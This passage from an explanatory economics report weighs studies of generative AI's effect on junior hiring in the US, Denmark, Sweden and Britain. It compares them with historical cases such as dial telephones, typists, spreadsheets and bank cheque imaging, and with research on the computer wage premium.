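Most of the fall came from hiring. Compared with other firms, adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter from 2023, while about one fewer left. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this an 80% reduction in hiring, because they divide the drop by an average of 5.06 junior hires a quarter. That seems to be the average for all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so hiring four fewer juniors is a cut of around 25%.

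The smaller figure also fits the other results better. A net loss of about three juniors per firm each quarter adds up to 26 over the nine quarters to March 2025. Adopters had roughly 225 juniors each, so this is a fall of about 12%, not far from the 9% in the main estimate. An 80% cut in hiring would have removed several times as many juniors.

The researchers also matched advertisements from 1,000 firms to standard lists of tasks. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI could do became rarer in adopters' junior advertisements, relative to other firms, but not in their senior ones, though the drop was only marginally significant. The researchers found no sign that tasks previously done mostly by senior staff were moving into junior jobs. This weighs against the idea that AI will let beginners take on harder work sooner, but advertisements may not mention everything a new recruit ends up doing.

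### How good a sign of adoption is one advertisement?

Advertisements for AI specialists are an imperfect measure of adoption, because a firm may never fill the post or may hire someone who achieves little. To check the measure, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at how people described their own jobs on LinkedIn. By late 2024, the share of descriptions mentioning generative AI terms had risen by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 at other firms, so the advertisements do reflect a real difference. But the adopters already stood out in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, when the share was 2.9% at those firms and 0.8% elsewhere.

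The measure also misses firms that use AI without recruiting for it, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements capture the use of general tools such as chatbots. Hosseini and Lichtinger reply that missed adopters end up in the comparison group, which should make the estimated effect too small. That is right if hiring an integrator is just a stronger form of ordinary AI use, but a firm that hires one may be reorganising its staff more generally and might have replaced trainees with experienced engineers anyway. Some of the advertisements came from consultancies that install AI for their clients, and the measure counts these as adopters too.

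The timing is also puzzling, because the fall began in the first quarter of 2023, when only around 500 of the 10,433 adopters had posted their first integrator advertisement. The main comparison is therefore between firms that eventually adopted AI and firms that didn't. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring juniors for work they expected AI to take over, since leaving a vacancy open costs less than making someone redundant later.

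When they instead tracked each firm from its own first advertisement, junior employment was flat for the two years before the advertisement. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This second comparison is better evidence that adoption had an effect. But it makes the explanation for the early start of the decline in the first comparison less convincing, because if firms had cut hiring well in advance, some of the fall should have appeared before the advertisement.

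Shocks other than AI seem less likely to explain this result than the results of the occupation studies. The fall in junior jobs remains when the researchers compare juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, and adopters had not cut jobs more than other firms after earlier unexpected changes in interest rates.

### No difference between Danish workplaces

Late in 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, 21% allowed it and 6% prohibited it.

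Two years after ChatGPT's release, earnings and hours had changed by about the same amount for chatbot users as for non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had also changed about as much as hours elsewhere, with any difference within 2%.

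In Denmark, early-career employment fell in several of the 11 exposed occupations, including software development and customer support, much as it did in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Early-career workers' share of staff at these workplaces stayed within a third of a percentage point of the level predicted from comparison workplaces. Workplaces that also bought a company chatbot and trained their staff showed no difference either.

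The work changed more than employment did. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with an AI initiative had taken on new tasks because of AI, compared with 8% at workplaces without one. About a third of the new tasks involved reviewing output or enforcing rules. Many teachers, for example, now check whether homework was written by AI. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, which may be why the time savings did not lead to fewer jobs.

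More encouragingly for newcomers, by December 2024 chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, most clearly into IT support and to some extent into clerical work, where employers don't insist on formal qualifications. Chatbots may have helped them get in, or people in an unfamiliar job may use chatbots more. The survey can't show who tried to enter these occupations and failed, because it only reached people who already worked in them.

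### What a null result can rule out

We learn little from a null result (an estimate that can't be distinguished from zero) if the estimate is imprecise or the expected effect is small. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) examine how large an effect such results leave possible. Their main test covers American studies that found no clear fall in employment in occupations exposed to generative AI.

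American workers report saving about 0.36 hours for every hour they spend using generative AI. If employers cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, an occupation that spent 10% of its working time using AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. Meng and Chen used the US household survey to re-estimate one of the studies that found no effect, and the data were compatible with a loss of up to about 3.9%. The finding of no effect therefore doesn't rule out that employers cut jobs in proportion to the time saved.

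The calculation assumes that time spent with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score, and Meng and Chen chose some of its details after seeing their results. The basic problem, which doesn't depend on those details, is that AI has saved only about 2% of all working time, and the household survey is too small to reliably detect a change in jobs of that size.

The Danish data are much more precise, but they could still have missed job cuts. About 76% of workers had used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 41% at workplaces that had done nothing. Users saved about 3% of their time, so the 35-point gap in use meant an extra saving of about 1% of all hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The estimate for total hours only rules out effects above 2%, so it would have missed the effect even if employers had turned all of that saving into job cuts.

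The estimate for early-career workers is more precise. In a workplace with 1,000 employees, of whom 80 (8%) are at the start of their careers, the largest fall in that share consistent with the Danish data is a third of a percentage point, to about 7.7%. If the number of older staff stayed the same, the workplace would lose between three and four young workers. The time saved was equivalent to about ten full-time jobs, so at most about a third of it could have translated into fewer jobs for young people. Losing that many workers would still cut the workplace's early-career jobs by about 4.5%.

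The largest possible fall in the early-career share at the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots would lower the share across all workplaces by 0.14 percentage points. The overall share fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adoption explains at most a small part of that fall, though by their numbers it could explain close to a quarter.

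These limits apply only to differences between workplaces. Chatbots were common even at workplaces without any initiative, and those employers may also have put off hiring because of chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said that AI had not affected their earnings. That is good evidence about people with jobs but weaker evidence about graduates who weren't hired, since the survey didn't include them.

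### Exposed employers in Sweden and Britain

Swedish records show a clearer fall in young people's employment than the Danish comparison does. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly tax declarations covering every employee in Sweden. It compares jobs with high and low AI exposure within the same employer, so a company-wide hiring freeze would not affect the result.

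By the first half of 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employer. For workers aged 26 to 30 the fall was 4.9%, while employment of those over 50 rose by 1.3%. The fall among the youngest workers came almost entirely from lower hiring. In an article for the website ProMarket, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues report that the change in separations was only about a quarter as large as the change in hires.

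There are two reasons for caution. The researchers have no data on which employers used AI, and young workers' employment in exposed jobs was already rising slightly before ChatGPT's release. That trend alone would not have produced the later fall, however.

Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London compared British firms by how much of their work AI could do. According to the university's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025), highly exposed firms cut total employment by 4.5% on average after ChatGPT's release, and junior posts by 5.8%. Average pay at these firms rose by more than £1,300 because senior staff made up a larger share of the workforce. High-paying firms had the largest falls, losing 9.6% of their jobs, while employment at low-paying firms hardly changed.

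This study also measures exposure to AI, not adoption. A high-paying software company that overhired during the pandemic would look much like one that was replacing juniors with AI. The Swedish design handles this problem better because it compares jobs within an employer.

### Two opposite findings on coding assistants

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant for programmers that firms buy by subscription, so licence records show which firms have it. In *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026) combined those records with LinkedIn data. Firms that adopted Copilot were about 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, and entry-level recruits accounted for the increase. New recruits also listed about 5% more skills outside programming, and no fewer coding skills. The researchers worked at LinkedIn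 and GitHub, which gave them unusually good data, but GitHub sells Copilot and so had an interest in the result.

The 5% increase is relative, so a firm that used to hire an engineer in 20 months out of 100 would now do so in 21. The measure also shows only whether a firm hired anyone in a given month, not how many people it hired. A large company that recruits engineers every month can't become more likely to do so, and if it cut its intake from 50 graduates to 30, the measure wouldn't change.

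In contrast, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, published in November 2026, finds that large firms that adopted a coding assistant hired fewer early-career workers from outside, while separations did not rise and internal transfers did not fall. Demand shifted towards people with advanced degrees, more industry experience and knowledge of the firm. Adopters had been growing faster before adoption, so a study that doesn't fully remove that growth will attribute extra hiring to the assistant. That could explain Baird and colleagues' result, though the two studies also cover different firms.

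Junior programmers whom the large adopters turned away may have joined smaller companies or taken other technical jobs. Neither study measures what happened in the whole market.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Evidence of AI use | What it measures | Data until | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertisement for an AI integrator | Number of junior staff, US | March 2025 | About 9% lower than at other firms |
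| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers say employer encourages chatbots | Early-career share of staff, Denmark | December 2024 | No difference, to within 0.33 points |
| Lodefalk and colleagues | None, exposure only | Jobs at ages 22–25 within an employer, Sweden | Mid-2025 | 5.5% lower in exposed jobs |
| King's College London | None, exposure only | Junior posts, UK | 2025 | 5.8% lower at exposed firms |
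| Baird and colleagues | Copilot licence | Chance of hiring an engineer in a month | Published 2026 | 3% to 5% higher, from entry-level hires |
| *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* | Adoption of a coding assistant | Outside hiring of early-career workers | Published 2026 | Fewer hires |

The periods the data cover may explain part of the difference between Denmark and Sweden. The Swedish fall for the youngest workers averaged only about 1% over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, but it reached 5.5% in the first half of 2025, and the Danish data stop just before then. But Hosseini and Lichtinger found a fall among American adopters by 2023, so timing doesn't explain why they differ from Danish ones.

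National hiring rules don't explain much either. Swedish law generally protects the longest-serving staff when an employer makes cuts, which gives employers a reason to hire fewer people instead of dismissing staff. Yet junior employment at American adopters, which face few such rules, also fell through slower hiring, not more departures. Humlum and Vestergaard say hiring and firing are about as easy in Denmark as in the United States, but Denmark shows no difference between adopters and other firms. Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen used a similar design to the Swedish one and found no comparable fall in Finland. The Swedish fall hardly changed when Lodefalk and colleagues gave their sample Finland's mix of industries and occupations and used the Finnish study's exposure measure, so those differences explain little of the gap.

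The way firms adopted AI seems a more promising explanation. Nearly half of the Danish employers encouraged chatbots, which may mean little more than telling staff they can use one to draft emails. Fewer than 4% of the American firms had advertised for someone to build AI into their work, and those firms may have wanted it to do whole tasks without a junior employee. This explanation fits American payroll data, in which young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But it is only a reasonable guess for now, because none of the firm studies records which tasks an employer has handed over to AI entirely.

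## Entry-level jobs that earlier office technologies removed or changed

When an American town switched its telephones to dial, the local newspaper usually printed the date, and it was clear which task the machines would take over. Researchers have no such clear record of AI in offices, and the studies of firms cover only two or three years. Records of older office technologies run for decades, so economists can separately follow the people who lost the work and the young people who would have started in it a few years later.

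### Telephone operators

In the early 1900s, telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The pace was exhausting, but the job paid more than factory work. In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators. AT&T, which ran most of the network, hired no Black operators until after 1940. Because up to 40% of operators left each year, far more women held the job at some point than at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation* that about 14% of white women born in the US around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

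With mechanical switching, callers turned a dial and equipment at the exchange made the connection. AT&T began recommending mechanical switching for large cities in 1917, and by 1940 about 60% of its telephones had dials. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, but that work was more complex, and telephone companies wanted experienced women to do it.

Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date each city's switch from manual to dial telephone exchanges. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because smaller cities usually converted all at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched. Using complete census records, they compared young women before and after the switch with young women in cities that still had manual exchanges. The comparison adjusts for city size because larger cities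 tended to switch earlier. Much of the remaining variation in timing looks accidental. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell at once by 50% to 80%. To find out what happened to women already in the job, the researchers traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. They matched the women's records using family trees that people had built on the genealogy site FamilySearch, because most women changed their names when they married. Where they could, they compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood.

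Telephone operators whose city had switched to automatic exchanges were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators ten years later. Those over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any paid work, while the effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. In cities with manual exchanges, former operators who kept working ended up in occupations that paid about 8% more than those of comparable women, but in cities that had switched the advantage was only about 2%. Ethel Best, who surveyed 78 displaced operators for the US Women's Bureau in the early 1930s, found 51 of them in work a year later. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

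Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. Their employment rate changed by only an estimated 0.03 percentage points relative to the comparison cities. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, and the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 points, so we can't quite rule out from this estimate alone that each lost job left one more young woman without work.

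Data on the jobs they took instead make this less likely. The table shows how much each occupation's share of young working women changed, in percentage points, after a city switched to dial telephones.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | -1.88 | -1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
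| Sales clerks | +0.18 | -0.02 |
| Other office clerks | -0.21 | -0.31 |

The restaurant figures and the secretarial figure for the older group are the only gains that clearly differ from zero. Teenagers mostly moved from switchboard work to waiting tables, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%. Women in their early twenties were more likely to find office work at similar pay, so their drop was negligible.

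Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed such workers locally. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take patient notes. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some employers had already wanted this kind of help but could not compete with the telephone company to hire young women. The new jobs did not appear everywhere, and young women's employment fell after the switch in the cities hit hardest by the early years of the Great Depression.

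### Typists and secretaries

Typing remained a common first office job for decades after the dial telephone was introduced. Beginners, nearly all of them women, typed letters and reports from handwriting, shorthand or recordings, often in a large room known as a typing pool. If the manager changed a paragraph, the typist might have to retype the page. The word processors that offices bought in the 1970s, and the personal computers that followed, removed the retyping. Once managers had computers on their own desks, many stopped giving their letters to a typist.

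The US household survey counted about 900,000 typists and 3.9 million secretaries in 1983. By the early 2020s, government estimates put "word processors and typists" at under 50,000, while there were still roughly 3.5 million secretaries and administrative assistants. These comparisons are rough because the official categories changed, but the gap between the two declines is far too large for that to explain. Total employment grew by more than half over the period, so secretaries' share of all jobs fell from nearly 4% to a little over 2%.

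Typists did only the task that the software made easy, while secretaries also kept the diary, booked travel, answered the telephone and knew whom to put through. Software later took over some of that work. According to The Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work suggests certain tasks and skills*, the number of secretaries fell by another 8.7% between 2012–16 and 2017–21, as shared calendars and office-management systems replaced appointment setting and travel booking.

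There is much less evidence on individual typists than on individual telephone operators. Counts of typists don't show how many became secretaries, retired or ended up in worse jobs.

The remaining office jobs seem to have become harder for later entrants to get. The economists Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe studied American advertisements for office support jobs between 2007 and 2016. They found that when firms began asking for new software skills in a given job, they also raised their other skill requirements and added tasks from higher-level office work. A school-leaver in 1975 could get a first office job by typing quickly and accurately, but forty years later employers expected other skills as well.

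### Bookkeeping clerks and the spreadsheet

Before 1979, junior bookkeeping clerks spent much of their time copying transactions into ledgers and adding up columns. When one figure changed, somebody had to recalculate every total that depended on it. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale that year and recalculated the totals instantly.

The popular account of what followed is optimistic. According to a 2015 broadcast of the American radio programme Planet Money, the United States had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping clerk jobs since 1980 and gained about 600,000 jobs for accountants. A Wall Street Journal column quoted by the blog Free Market Alternative (2026) uses the same story as a reason not to expect mass job losses from AI.

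The popular figure for lost jobs is plausible. In the census data Autor and Thompson used, the number of accounting clerks fell by 510,000 between 1980 and 2018, and the popular figure dates from a few years before 2018.

The growth in the number of accountants since 1983 depends on the end year chosen. The household survey found about 1.1 million accountants and auditors in 1983. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis of official data that found 1.6 million, which would be a gain of about 500,000. But the same analysis found that the number had dropped by 340,000 in five years, so at the earlier level the gain would have been over 800,000. Evans points out in *Predicting AI job exposure* that the number of accountants kept rising through a century of automation, from calculating machines to cloud software. An occupation exposed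 to automation therefore doesn't necessarily shrink, although the number of accountants has fallen in recent years. Weak demand doesn't seem to be the cause, since companies complain that they can't find enough accountants and fewer candidates are taking the professional exam.

The popular account also overstates the spreadsheet's effect on bookkeeping jobs. The number of full-time bookkeeping clerks in the United States fell 14%, from 1.13 million in 2001 to 0.98 million in 2003, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from the St. Louis Fed. That was more than two decades after VisiCalc and around the time of a recession. Counts that include part-time and self-employed clerks are higher but have also fallen, from 1,735,800 jobs in 2022 (O*NET OnLine) to 1,532,400 in 2025 (the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*). Spreadsheets can hardly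 explain this 12% drop. Over the whole period, clerks also lost work to payroll programs, online banking and accounting packages that record a sale as it happens.

Even if the numbers were exactly right, a beginner would learn little from subtracting the lost jobs from the gained ones. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, bookkeeping clerks typically need some college but no degree or previous experience, and they receive training at work. Accountants usually need a bachelor's degree. A 19-year-old who would have become a clerk in 1978 would need several years of study to take one of the new accounting jobs instead.

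There is little direct evidence on what happened to the clerks already in the job. The number of clerks fell by only about 1% a year between 1980 and 2018. Far more than 1% of clerks leave in a normal year, so most employers could have cut clerk jobs without dismissing anyone.

### One bank, two floors

Managers also influence what a technology does to beginners' jobs, and national counts can't show this. For *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) interviewed and observed staff in two departments of a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank. In 1994 the bank began photographing cheques and using software to read the amounts. Both departments adopted the technology, and most staff in both were women with a high school education.

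The downstairs department processed deposits. Each proof machine operator took a bundle of cheques, removed the staples, typed in the amounts, checked the total against the deposit slip and traced any error. By 1999 software could read the amounts on about 57% of cheques. Managers followed a template from the equipment vendor and divided the remaining work into three jobs. Preparers removed staples and turned the cheques to face the same way, keyers typed in amounts that the software couldn't read, and balancers traced errors on screen.

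The old job of proof machine operator had paid $10.03 an hour, in 1998 dollars. In the new jobs, preparers earned $9.51, balancers $11.00 and the fastest keyers $13.50 with bonuses. The bank recruited its balancers from the proof machine operators and gave them 36 hours of classes and two weeks of support. It found that most managed the change. The number of workers needed per million cheques fell from 67 to 53. But the bank was buying other banks, and its daily volume rose from 1 million cheques to 2.8 million, so the department more than doubled and nobody lost their job.

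The upstairs department handled the 3% or so of cheques that needed individual attention, such as those that would overdraw an account. Separate groups of clerks checked signatures, stopped payments and dealt with overdrafts, all searching through boxes of paper for the same cheques. The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". On the staff's advice, the bank made each clerk responsible for every problem on a set of customer accounts.

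Reorganising the work cut the number of clerks needed for 65,000 problem cheques a day from 650 to 530 before the imaging system was running, and the system then cut it to 470. About two-thirds of the saving therefore came from the reorganisation, though managers might not have attempted it if they had not expected the new technology. Reported average pay rose from $10.64 an hour before the change to $13.50 in 1998. The first figure seems to leave out the better-paid fifth of the staff and the second seems to include everyone, so the true rise was probably smaller.

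In 1998, jobs downstairs at the bank were still easy to get, but the simplest one paid about 5% less than the old job and no longer covered the whole process. Jobs upstairs were better than they had been ten years earlier, but harder to get. The bank now asked candidates to describe problems they had solved, and several supervisors had to approve each candidate. According to the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same researchers, managers said the new process favoured applicants with at least some college education. High school graduates had held almost all of the 180 jobs that disappeared upstairs.

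The technology allowed either narrow or broad jobs, and some banks that installed the same imaging systems kept narrow jobs in exceptions processing, the department upstairs. Autor and colleagues suggest that splitting the work made sense downstairs, in deposit processing, because removing staples doesn't help anyone find an error. They suggest that combining tasks was useful upstairs because a clerk who has just stopped a payment can see that the overdraft on the same account is probably a mistake.

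### Why shrinking occupations grow older

About 30% of the upstairs clerks at Cabot Bank left each year. If 195 of the 650 left in the year of the reorganisation, the bank would have needed to hire only 75 people, instead of the usual 195, to finish the year with 530. Hiring would have fallen by more than 60% without any dismissals. The clerks who stayed would have been a year older, with far fewer newcomers to bring the average age down.

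Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is "Getting Old"*, tested whether this happens in declining occupations generally. They reasoned that older workers tend to stay in a declining occupation because their skills are worth most there. Young people have less to lose by choosing other work, and employers who expect an occupation to shrink stop recruiting them for it. Autor and Dorn therefore expected the average age to rise faster in declining occupations than in others.

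One study compared 330 occupations that together covered all American employment from 1980 to 2005. The average age of workers rose by 3.3 years, mainly because the baby-boom generation was ageing. In an occupation that lost one percentage point of all employment, a very large fall, the average age rose by a further 0.8 years. The share of its workers aged 16 to 29 fell by 2.7 points more than average, while the shares of middle-aged and older workers rose. The average age also rose faster in occupations built on routine work than in others whose size had changed by the same amount. Six of the ten most routine occupations were clerical or accounting jobs.

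The number of operators in the telephone industry had also fallen earlier, from 182,000 in 1930 to 153,000 in 1940, a drop of 16%. Feigenbaum and Gross report shares that imply the number who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell by about 61%, from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of all other operators rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. Jobs for young women starting work therefore declined much more than the total did.

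Autor and Dorn's finding closely resembles the recent American payroll data, in which hiring of young workers fell but their departures did not rise. However, Autor and Dorn had only census counts, so they could not tell whether fewer young people had entered an occupation or more had left it.

The resemblance is also weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because occupations can age for other reasons. A general hiring slowdown makes them older, and young people may avoid an occupation that they think is dying or that has become less attractive, as seems to be happening in accountancy. The occupations in Autor and Dorn's study also aged over a period of 25 years, whereas the youngest group in the payroll data shrank markedly in under four years, while total employment in the most exposed occupations kept growing. That looks more like a change in whom employers hire than the slow decline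 of an occupation.

A shrinking occupation still recruits. O\*NET OnLine gives a projection from 2022 that the number of bookkeeping clerks would fall by 6% over ten years, or about 10,800 jobs a year. There would still be 183,900 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who leave. Employers could make this reduction by not replacing about one in 18 of the clerks who leave.

The jobs that young people take instead of routine ones depend largely on their education. Autor and Dorn also compared 722 local areas across the United States. Routine jobs later declined more in areas where they had made up a larger share of employment. If one area's routine share was 10 percentage points higher than another's, the share of its young workers without college education who held routine jobs fell by about 4.6 points more per decade. Nearly all of that extra fall was offset by a rise in low-paid work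 such as cleaning, caring and labouring. For young people with at least some college, the extra fall was 1.8 points, and most of it was offset by a rise in well-paid professional and technical jobs. Older workers with college education were more likely to move into low-paid work than into well-paid work.

### How far these cases apply to AI

AT&T took until 1978 to convert its last telephone exchange to dial, and preparing an exchange usually took two or three years. But when a city switched, its young operators could lose most of their jobs overnight. Feigenbaum and Gross think most automation today will happen more gradually, which would give young people more time to adjust their education and choice of career.

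That may be too optimistic about AI, which about half of American employees started using in under four years. A student choosing a degree has to guess which junior jobs will exist four years later. But much of this use is occasional, while a dial exchange replaced most of its young operators at once. The right comparison is with how quickly employers hand whole tasks to AI, which no survey measures well.

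AI also affects a much wider range of tasks than the earlier tools did. Mechanical switching only connected local calls, so a young woman who could no longer become an operator could learn to type. AI can draft, calculate, look things up and write code, and a junior analyst's closest alternatives, such as accounting, marketing or programming, involve the same tasks. The professional jobs that young college-educated workers moved into between 1980 and 2005 include many of the occupations now most exposed to AI. In this respect the telephone case probably makes the outlook for today's graduates seem better than it is.

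Dial telephones hurt older operators most, while the young women who came after them found other work. With AI, the losses so far have fallen mainly on people trying to enter an occupation. The changes on the upstairs floor at Cabot Bank more closely resemble this pattern, because the bank kept its existing clerks, trained them for broader work and raised its requirements for new hires.

Later cohorts of young women did well after telephone companies introduced dialing, largely because other employers were creating jobs for them. Private employment outside white-collar industries has also grown in recent years, by 4.1% between November 2022 and early 2026, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

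But the jobs that are growing may not be close substitutes for the ones that are disappearing. A finance graduate who becomes a home health aide gives up far more pay than the roughly 2% that teenage girls lost because of dial telephones. Growth elsewhere also may not make up for the losses while employers in general are hiring little. Dial telephones did reduce young women's employment in the cities where the Depression had been most severe.

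## Whether earlier computer skills raised pay

Offices kept most of their secretaries after the typing pools closed, and those secretaries had to learn word processing and, later, spreadsheets. Economists argued for about twenty years over whether employers paid office workers more for skills like these. They began by comparing the pay of people who used computers with that of people who didn't, as many people now do with AI, but this turned out to be a poor measure of what the skill was worth.

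### The computer premium

In October 1984 and October 1989 the US household survey asked workers whether they used a computer directly at work. The share who did rose from 24.6% to 37.4%, and in 1989 they earned about 38% more an hour than everyone else. They also had more education and worked more often in offices, so part of that gap had nothing to do with computers. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, a working paper that a journal published in 1993, tried to separate the two with a wage regression:

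ln W = βX + αC + ε

W is a worker's hourly wage, and C is 1 if the worker uses a computer at work and 0 otherwise. X is the other characteristics the survey recorded, such as education, experience, sex, race, region and union membership, and β is what each of them adds to pay. ε covers influences on pay that the survey missed. The regression compares computer users with non-users who have the same X, and α is the pay difference that remains. Because the wage is in logarithms, an α of 0.188 means a premium of about 21% (e^0.188 − 1).

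α measures the effect of computer use on pay only if C is unrelated to ε. If firms gave computers to their most diligent staff, and diligence also raises pay, α includes the reward for diligence.

| What the 1989 comparison holds constant | Extra hourly pay of computer users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% |
| Education, experience and other personal details | 20.6% |
| The same, plus broad occupation | 17.6% |
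| The same, with narrower occupations | 13.9% |
| The same, plus industry | 11.4% |

The estimated pay premium for computer use shrinks with each added control. Krueger recognized this as a problem, since it suggests that the survey may have missed other differences that affect pay. But controlling for occupation may also hide part of the benefit, if people get into better-paid occupations by learning to use a computer. Krueger settled on a premium of roughly 10% to 15%.

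Secretaries were the largest narrowly defined occupation in the survey, and the share using computers rose from 46% in 1984 to 77% in 1989. Those who used computers earned about 6% more than other secretaries in 1984 and 9% more in 1989. Krueger also telephoned temporary employment agencies in four cities, and 83 answered at least some of the questions. Of these, 84% tested applicants' computer skills. On average, they quoted $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them, a difference of 40%.

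The agencies' figure probably overstates the skill's lasting value. About 62% of the agencies trained secretaries before placing them, nearly always at the agency's expense. Krueger reasonably took this as a sign that the skill paid well. It also suggests that people could learn the skill fairly quickly, so other secretaries would have had good reason to learn it too.

The evidence most relevant to beginners came from 4,684 people who were in high school in 1980, had no further education and were about 20 to 22 years old in 1984. Those who had ever used a computer in a job earned about 11% more than those who hadn't. The difference barely changed when Krueger held constant their school grades, their parents' education and their scores in a test of reading, vocabulary and mathematics. But higher test scores went with slightly lower pay in this group, so the test may have been a poor measure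 of what employers valued.

Krueger's main argument against selection was that the pay premium for computer users did not fall between 1984 and 1989. If employers had given computers to their most favoured employees first, the premium should have shrunk as computers spread to more ordinary workers. Another of his results fits less well with the idea that computer skills raised pay. E-mail was the computer task associated with the highest pay, which Krueger thought was probably because senior executives used it. If so, the higher pay reflected their seniority rather than their skill with e-mail.

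### Pencils

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The returns to computer use revisited*, applied the same kind of regression to three large surveys of German workers. The computer premium in Germany was very similar to the American one. But the premiums for using a calculator, a telephone or a pencil at work, and for working sitting down, were also large.

Nearly everyone can use a pencil or sit at a desk, so employers have no reason to pay extra for either ability. But people who sat at a desk with a telephone and a pencil tended to be clerks, managers and technicians, while those who didn't tended to work on building sites or production lines. The survey's questions about education and experience didn't fully capture the difference between these groups, so it showed up in the regression as higher pay for using a pencil. The higher pay estimated for computer use could have arisen in the same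 way.

The pencil result doesn't show that computer skills were worth nothing, because the same regression could be wrong about pencils and still partly right about computers. Computers might also raise the pay of people who never touch one, such as an accountant whose assistant runs the spreadsheet. A comparison of users with non-users would count that gain as non-users' pay and so understate the effect of computers. Even so, many economists took the pencil result as settling the matter. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a later study of American data published by the Levy Economics Institute, also found that estimates of the return to computer use were too high.

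### Pay before the computer arrived

A more direct check looks at what computer users earned before they had computers. Suppose a firm has 100 clerks. Forty earn $20 an hour because their managers rate them highly, and 60 earn $16. The firm buys 40 computers and gives 30 to the better-paid clerks and 10 to the others. It then raises each user's pay by 2% for the new skill and leaves everyone else's pay unchanged.

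| Earlier pay | Clerks with a computer | Clerks without | Pay now, with | Pay now, without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 30 | 10 | $20.40 | $20.00 | 2% |
| $16 | 10 | 50 | $16.32 | $16.00 | 2% |
| All clerks | 40 | 60 | $19.38 | $16.67 | 16% |

A survey taken after the computers arrive, with no record of earlier pay, produces only the bottom row, which would suggest that using a computer raises pay by 16%. But before the computers arrived, the 40 users already earned $19 on average and the other 60 clerks earned $16.67, a gap of 14%. Among clerks who earned the same before, computer users now earn 2% more.

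French data showed a similar pattern. In *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection*, Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz (1999) followed individual workers and their employers. Computer users earned 15% to 20% more than non-users, but they had already earned more before they started using computers. Using a computer added about 2%. In an earlier version of the study, Entorf and colleagues calculated that the return could not exceed 4%, even allowing for errors in the data.

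The French computer users were also less likely to lose their jobs, unless a downturn lasted too long. Computer skills may have improved job security more than pay, although firms may have kept the workers they rated highly, who were also the ones with computers.

Studies that follow the same people can measure the effect of computer use only from workers who start or stop using a computer. Employers rarely cut someone's pay when they stop, so the measured effect is too small. The method also works only if whatever else set computer users apart had the same effect on pay every year. In Britain, where pay gaps had widened since the early 1980s, able workers' pay may have been rising faster than other people's in any case, which would make their new computers seem to raise pay more than they did. DiNardo and Pischke suggested this as a reason why such studies gave different answers for Britain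 and for France, where pay gaps had not widened. The French 2% is the better estimate, but it is probably nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle.

### Why the pencil premium disappeared

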